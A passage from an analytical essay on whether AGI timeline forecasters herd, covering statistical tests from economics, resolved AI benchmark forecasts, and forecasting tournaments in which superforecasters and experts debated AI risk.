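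Shared evidence can't easily explain such a large difference. The leaders answered more than two years after the researchers and had seen much more progress, but they were only slightly more certain. Their median dates for a 25% and a 50% chance were 2030 and 2033, which implies a typical stated standard deviation of about 0.8 on the log scale, compared with about 0.9 for the researchers' HLMI forecasts. If the two groups had started with the same level of disagreement, the added certainty would predict a fall of roughly 20%, but the actual difference is about 46%.

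Selection could account for most of the rest. People who expect AGI in 100 years are unlikely to devote their careers to its dangers or to be invited to a summit about them. If we kept only the half of the 2023 researchers with the earlier HLMI dates, the ratio between the quartile waits would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, close to the leaders' 2, without anyone changing their forecast. Lifland used to correct for this. According to the AI Futures Project, in 2021 he generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates, and his own median was 2060.

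Mutual influence may also have narrowed the range of the leaders' answers. Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos and had thought about these questions long before. That is a fair defence against the charge that the memos swayed the poll, but people who have discussed AGI with each other for years would already know their colleagues' views.

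## Tests that use outcomes or observed influence

Close agreement, like that of the safety leaders, looks the same whether people copied one another or reached similar dates separately. Outcomes can help to distinguish the two, because herding affects where forecasts fall relative to what happens. Records of what people forecast before and after a discussion can also help. Economists have thousands of outcomes to test forecasts against. AGI dates have no outcome yet, so the best substitutes are resolved questions about nearer events and two projects in which forecasters with opposing views spent weeks trying to persuade each other.

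### Comparing errors with disagreement

If forecasters agree closely and all turn out badly wrong, copying is an obvious possible explanation. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, looked for this pattern among stock analysts. Their data were forecasts of annual earnings per share from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 American companies, 445 in the EU, 402 in Japan and 302 in Britain. About 11 analysts followed a typical American company. For each group of companies, they divided the typical error of the analysts' average forecast by the typical disagreement between analysts, measured as a standard deviation.

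| Companies | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|
| EU | about 7 |
| US, in the S&P index of large companies | about 10 |
| Britain and Japan | about 20 |
| US, all companies | about 40 |

Their summary gives a lower range of 3 to 10, still far above the ratio near 1 that they expected. They reasoned that independent analysts would disagree with each other by about as much as their forecasts missed the outcome. They concluded that only copying could explain the difference, with each analyst gradually moving towards the others' average. Gualdi and De Martino use the same benchmark of 1 and cite a study of similar data that classed about 75% of analysts as herding and about 10% as anti-herding.

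But shared information can produce a high ratio of error to disagreement without any copying. Suppose ten analysts read the same company report and independently forecast earnings of about $1.00 a share, with a standard deviation of 2 cents. Then a factory burns down and the company earns 80 cents. The forecasts are off by about 20 cents, ten times their standard deviation.

Guedj and Bouchaud considered a version of this objection. They replied that such large errors show the information was ambiguous, so competent people working alone should have disagreed much more. This reply holds if the errors came from evidence that people could read in different ways, but unforeseeable events, such as a fire, cause errors without making analysts disagree beforehand. Repeating last year's earnings was about as accurate as the analysts' year-ahead forecasts, which suggests that much of the error was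 unforeseeable. If all the analysts had followed that rule, they would have agreed perfectly without reading each other's work, and the ratio would have been infinite.

Their case is stronger for forecasts made just before the announcement. Most of the year's fires have already happened by then, yet the errors had shrunk only a little and the analysts still agreed closely. But a few disasters could account for much of the gap between error and disagreement, because the error is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. If analysts disagree by 1 cent about every company, and their average misses by 1 cent for 99 companies and by $1 for the hundredth, the overall ratio of error to disagreement is about 10.

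Under the earlier model of shared and private evidence, the ratio for a large group of honest forecasters equals √(h/s), where h is the precision of the shared evidence and s is the precision of each person's private evidence. A ratio of 10 requires shared evidence 100 times as precise as the private evidence, which seems possible for analysts who all depend on the same company reports. A ratio of 40 requires it to be 1,600 times as precise, which is hard to believe. Herding alone is also an implausible explanation, since raising the ratio from 1 to 40 would require every analyst to move 97.5% of the way to the average. Unforeseeable events probably explain a large part of the highest ratio.

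The ratio would be even less informative for AGI, which will arrive only once. If the date surprises everyone, the ratio will be high whether or not anyone copied.

### Counting forecasts that overshoot

In *Who Herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati proposed a better test that uses only the direction of each error. Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 3%, and one forecaster privately expects 5%, with inflation equally likely to be higher or lower than that. To avoid standing out, the forecaster publishes 4%. The published forecast is too high only if inflation comes in below 4%, which might have a 30% chance. An anti-herding forecaster who published 6% might be too high 70% of the time.

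The test therefore calculates the share of forecasts above the consensus that exceeded the outcome, and the share of those below the consensus that fell short of it. Without herding, both shares should be about one half. If 7 of the 20 forecasts above the consensus prove too high, the first share is 35%. If 9 of the 20 below it prove too low, the second is 45%. The average of the two is 40%, which points to herding. An average above 50% points to anti-herding.

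In the South African inflation data, Pierdzioch and colleagues counted 1,426 forecasts above the previous month's consensus, of which 619 (43%) were too high, and 1,234 below it, of which 481 (39%) were too low. The average of the two shares is 41%. Its standard error is at most ¼√(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of forecasts above and below the consensus, which gives about one percentage point here. Chance would very rarely produce an average so far from 50%, although many of the forecasts concern the same month and so provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

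Averaging the two shares protects the test against shared surprises. If an oil shock pushes inflation above everyone's forecast, 0% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high and 100% of those below it are too low, so the average is still 50%. The fire that raised the error ratio to 10 would therefore not have produced a herding result in this test.

However, when Pierdzioch and colleagues replaced the previous month's consensus with the current month's, their result changed from herding to anti-herding. They distrust the second result because forecasters could not have known the full current consensus when they submitted their own numbers, and because a test that uses the current consensus tends to indicate anti-herding even when forecasts are unbiased.

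Suppose the consensus is 3% and inflation turns out to be 4%. Every forecast below 3% is too low, so the share of below-consensus forecasts that are too low is 100%. The average of that share and the share of above-consensus forecasts that are too high therefore can't be less than 50%. The same is true for any single outcome above or below the consensus. A result below 50% can come only from combining several outcomes, and only if most forecasts tend to be on the same side of the consensus as the outcome. That often happens with last month's consensus, because news since then has moved most forecasters in the right direction, but rarely with the current consensus, which has roughly half the forecasts on each side.

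This also limits what the test can show about AGI forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and someone applies the test to every date that forecasters gave in 2025. Those dates all share one outcome and one consensus, so the result will be at least 50% even if all the forecasters herded. Detecting herding with this test requires many questions with separate answers.

### How noise imitates both results

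Many studies applying these ideas to economic forecasts have found anti-herding. Clements lists twelve studies published from 2010 to 2016 that used various methods, and eight of them report anti-herding. Jan-Christoph Rülke is an author of all eight, so they are not eight independent findings.

Clements argues that noise can explain such results. For example, an economist who ignores other people's forecasts might estimate inflation at 3%, the same as the consensus, but publish 4% because of a spreadsheet error. The forecast is above the consensus and will probably be too high, so the Bernhardt test counts it towards anti-herding. The next quarter, the economist fixes the error and returns to 3%. Another common test checks whether people revise their forecasts towards the earlier consensus, and it counts this correction as herding.

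Slow updating can have the same effect. If a forecaster still says 5% after the others have cut their estimates to 4%, that forecast is probably too high, which resembles anti-herding. When the forecaster later catches up with the others, the change resembles herding.

Clements found both patterns in the same survey of American economists. He applied the tests to individuals, about 150 at each forecasting distance. Around 60% of inflation forecasters appeared to herd by the revision test, while a regression version of the Bernhardt test indicated anti-herding for about half of them. These results contradict each other if they describe what the forecasters intended, but noise would produce both. He also adapted a test by Gallo, Granger and Jeon so that this kind of noise doesn't affect one part of it, and that part detected influence in relatively few forecasters.

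AGI dates are probably noisier than inflation forecasts because they depend so much on a question's wording. Under a revision test, any unusually early or late answer that later moved back towards the middle would count as herding, even if the move was only noise.

### Resolved AI forecasts as a substitute

Since forecasts of AGI dates have not resolved yet, an analyst could test whether the same people herd on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Epoch AI reviewed one suitable set of forecasts, in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The group was far from typical, since half expected HLMI by 2030. But it included some of the modelers whose AGI dates people follow most, such as Cotra, who finished third, and Wildeford, who finished fourteenth.

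| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

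These medians show how far off the crowd was but not how much its members disagreed, so they can't provide the error ratio or the Bernhardt result. But they illustrate why the ratio would be hard to interpret. The survey gave everyone an outdated starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts seemed to expect revenue to double or triple. If half the group had doubled the $4.7 billion and half had tripled it, the average forecast would have been about $11.8 billion, with a standard deviation of $2.4 billion. The error would have been about eight times the disagreement, slightly above the ratio for European stock analysts, even though everyone had worked alone from the same number.

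In another case, the median expert on LEAP, the repeated expert panel, predicted in late 2025 that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the best score by the end of 2026 can't be lower than that. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 hard problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

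An error of at least 19 points is consistent with either independent forecasts or extreme agreement. If the experts' forecasts for 2026 had a standard deviation of 19 points, the ratio of error to standard deviation would be at least 1. If the standard deviation was 2 points, the ratio would be at least 9.5. The institute reports that panelists disagreed substantially. For 2030, a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%, nearly twice the median expert's figure. This disagreement makes a very high ratio less likely, but it doesn't establish how widely the experts' 2026 forecasts were spread.

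To run the Bernhardt test properly, an analyst would need four things for every question:

- each person's own forecast, with the date they made it;
- the consensus that this person could have seen at the time;
- the outcome;
- whether the person had given an earlier answer before seeing anyone else's.

The organisers of these surveys should have most of what this test needs, but they mainly lack separate outcomes. Telling a true rate of 41% from 50% takes about 120 forecasts, half on each side of the consensus and each with its own outcome. Even then, the test would miss the difference about half the time. Hundreds of people forecasting one benchmark don't meet that requirement, because their forecasts share one outcome. Five benchmarks in one year also fall far short, since a single strong model can raise all five scores.

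Even a clear result might not apply to AGI dates, because herding on AGI could be stronger or weaker than herding on benchmarks. A benchmark has a current score and usually a recent trend, so forecasters can work out an answer on their own. AGI has neither, which gives people more reason to rely on other people's forecasts. AGI forecasts may also go unscored for decades. On the other hand, some people have built their careers around early AGI dates and would find it hard to join a later consensus, while nobody's reputation or choice of career depends on a forecast for OSWorld.

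Accuracy on short-term questions has also been little help in deciding whose AGI dates to trust. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the others but scored about the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in that tournament, described next, were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Their shared error looks like that of the stock analysts and has the same two possible explanations.

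### Four months of paid persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, put 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in direct contact and recorded their answers throughout. Participants considered 59 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say, which gave people a reason to learn what the consensus was.

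*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Over the first three, participants could see progressively more. They first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could revise their answers after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and revised again.

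Seeing each other's views was not enough to bring the two sides close together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

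Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster's final date for an advanced AI system was 2060, and the median expert's was 2046. The criteria resembled those of the strong Metaculus question, but the system had to play *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model Ferrari. Counting from the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' date was about 1.6 times as far away as the experts'. These final dates don't show how far apart the groups were in June, so we can't use them to measure convergence on this question.

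The gap between the two medians, about 0.5 on the log scale, was also modest compared with how unsure people were. The superforecasters' typical 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 on that scale, and the experts' range implies about 0.75. The groups differed more on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 21% chance, and experts gave it 46%.

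The teams had also seen outside forecasts. One team's summary cited Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd, and suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had thought hard about the question. The same team noted that the date on the weak Metaculus question had moved six years closer that year, and it cited the AI Impacts survey's date of 2059. The superforecasters' final date was 2060, one year later, which may be a coincidence. The teams could therefore have been relying on the same few sources before they discussed AGI.

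A survey after the tournament gives a rough check for pressure to agree within teams. Participants answered it without collaborating and without rewards for accuracy, so if their teams had pressured them to agree, their answers might have moved back. One question, on the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the survey. Superforecasters gave a median of about 3% both times. The experts' median fell from 17% to 10%, closer to the superforecasters', whereas one would expect the groups to move apart if the debate had pressured them to agree. But only 10 of these experts had answered during the tournament, compared with 58 afterwards, so much of the fall could come from the change in who answered.

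Several participants thought the format made persuasion difficult. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, long enough to forget the argument, and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities encouraged "tribal stubbornness". A commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament was therefore a weaker test of influence than one would expect from four months of debate.

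### A closer debate with a similar result

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more contact, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

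| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap fell by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The gap fell by only 8% in log odds, a scale on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%.

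Not all of that change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had paid attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, which was news that everyone had seen. The institute had also picked people because they strongly disagreed, and people chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again.

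The project also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the groups gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They disagreed mostly about what would follow. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what had happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

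### What weak convergence implies

These projects make it less plausible that forecasters with settled opinions herd just because they see other forecasts. If dozens of hours of argument barely move them, a glance at the Metaculus date probably won't move them far either. The Zurich students, by contrast, converged quickly because they had no settled opinions about Swiss crime statistics. When established forecasters on opposite sides move closer together, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, new evidence or a joint project is a more likely explanation than mere exposure to each other's numbers.

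But the debates began after people had made up their minds. Someone new to the subject has no date to defend and may take one from a respected source, as the deference survey suggests many do. If most herding happens when people first choose a date, a later debate between opponents would show almost none. The people in the 2023 project were also probably among the hardest to persuade, since the organisers had chosen them for their disagreement.

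People may also listen mainly to their own side. In the 2023 project, both groups thought a change in their peers' forecasts would be among the events that would most change their own. The institute thinks the likelier reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though it couldn't rule out ordinary social deference. Either way, forecasters who say this are not independent of their peers, even if they ignore their opponents.

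The 2022 tournament's records could help to test this, because its participants discussed the questions in separate groups. A persuasive teammate influences only one group, whereas news about AI reaches them all. Suppose the organisers had assigned people at random to groups of ten, and individuals' log waits had a standard deviation of 0.8. By chance alone, the groups' average log waits would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If that figure were about 0.25 before the discussion but 0.5 afterwards, teammates must have influenced one another. Comparing the accuracy of each group's forecasts on the 38 resolved questions before and after discussion could then show whether the influence was excessive.
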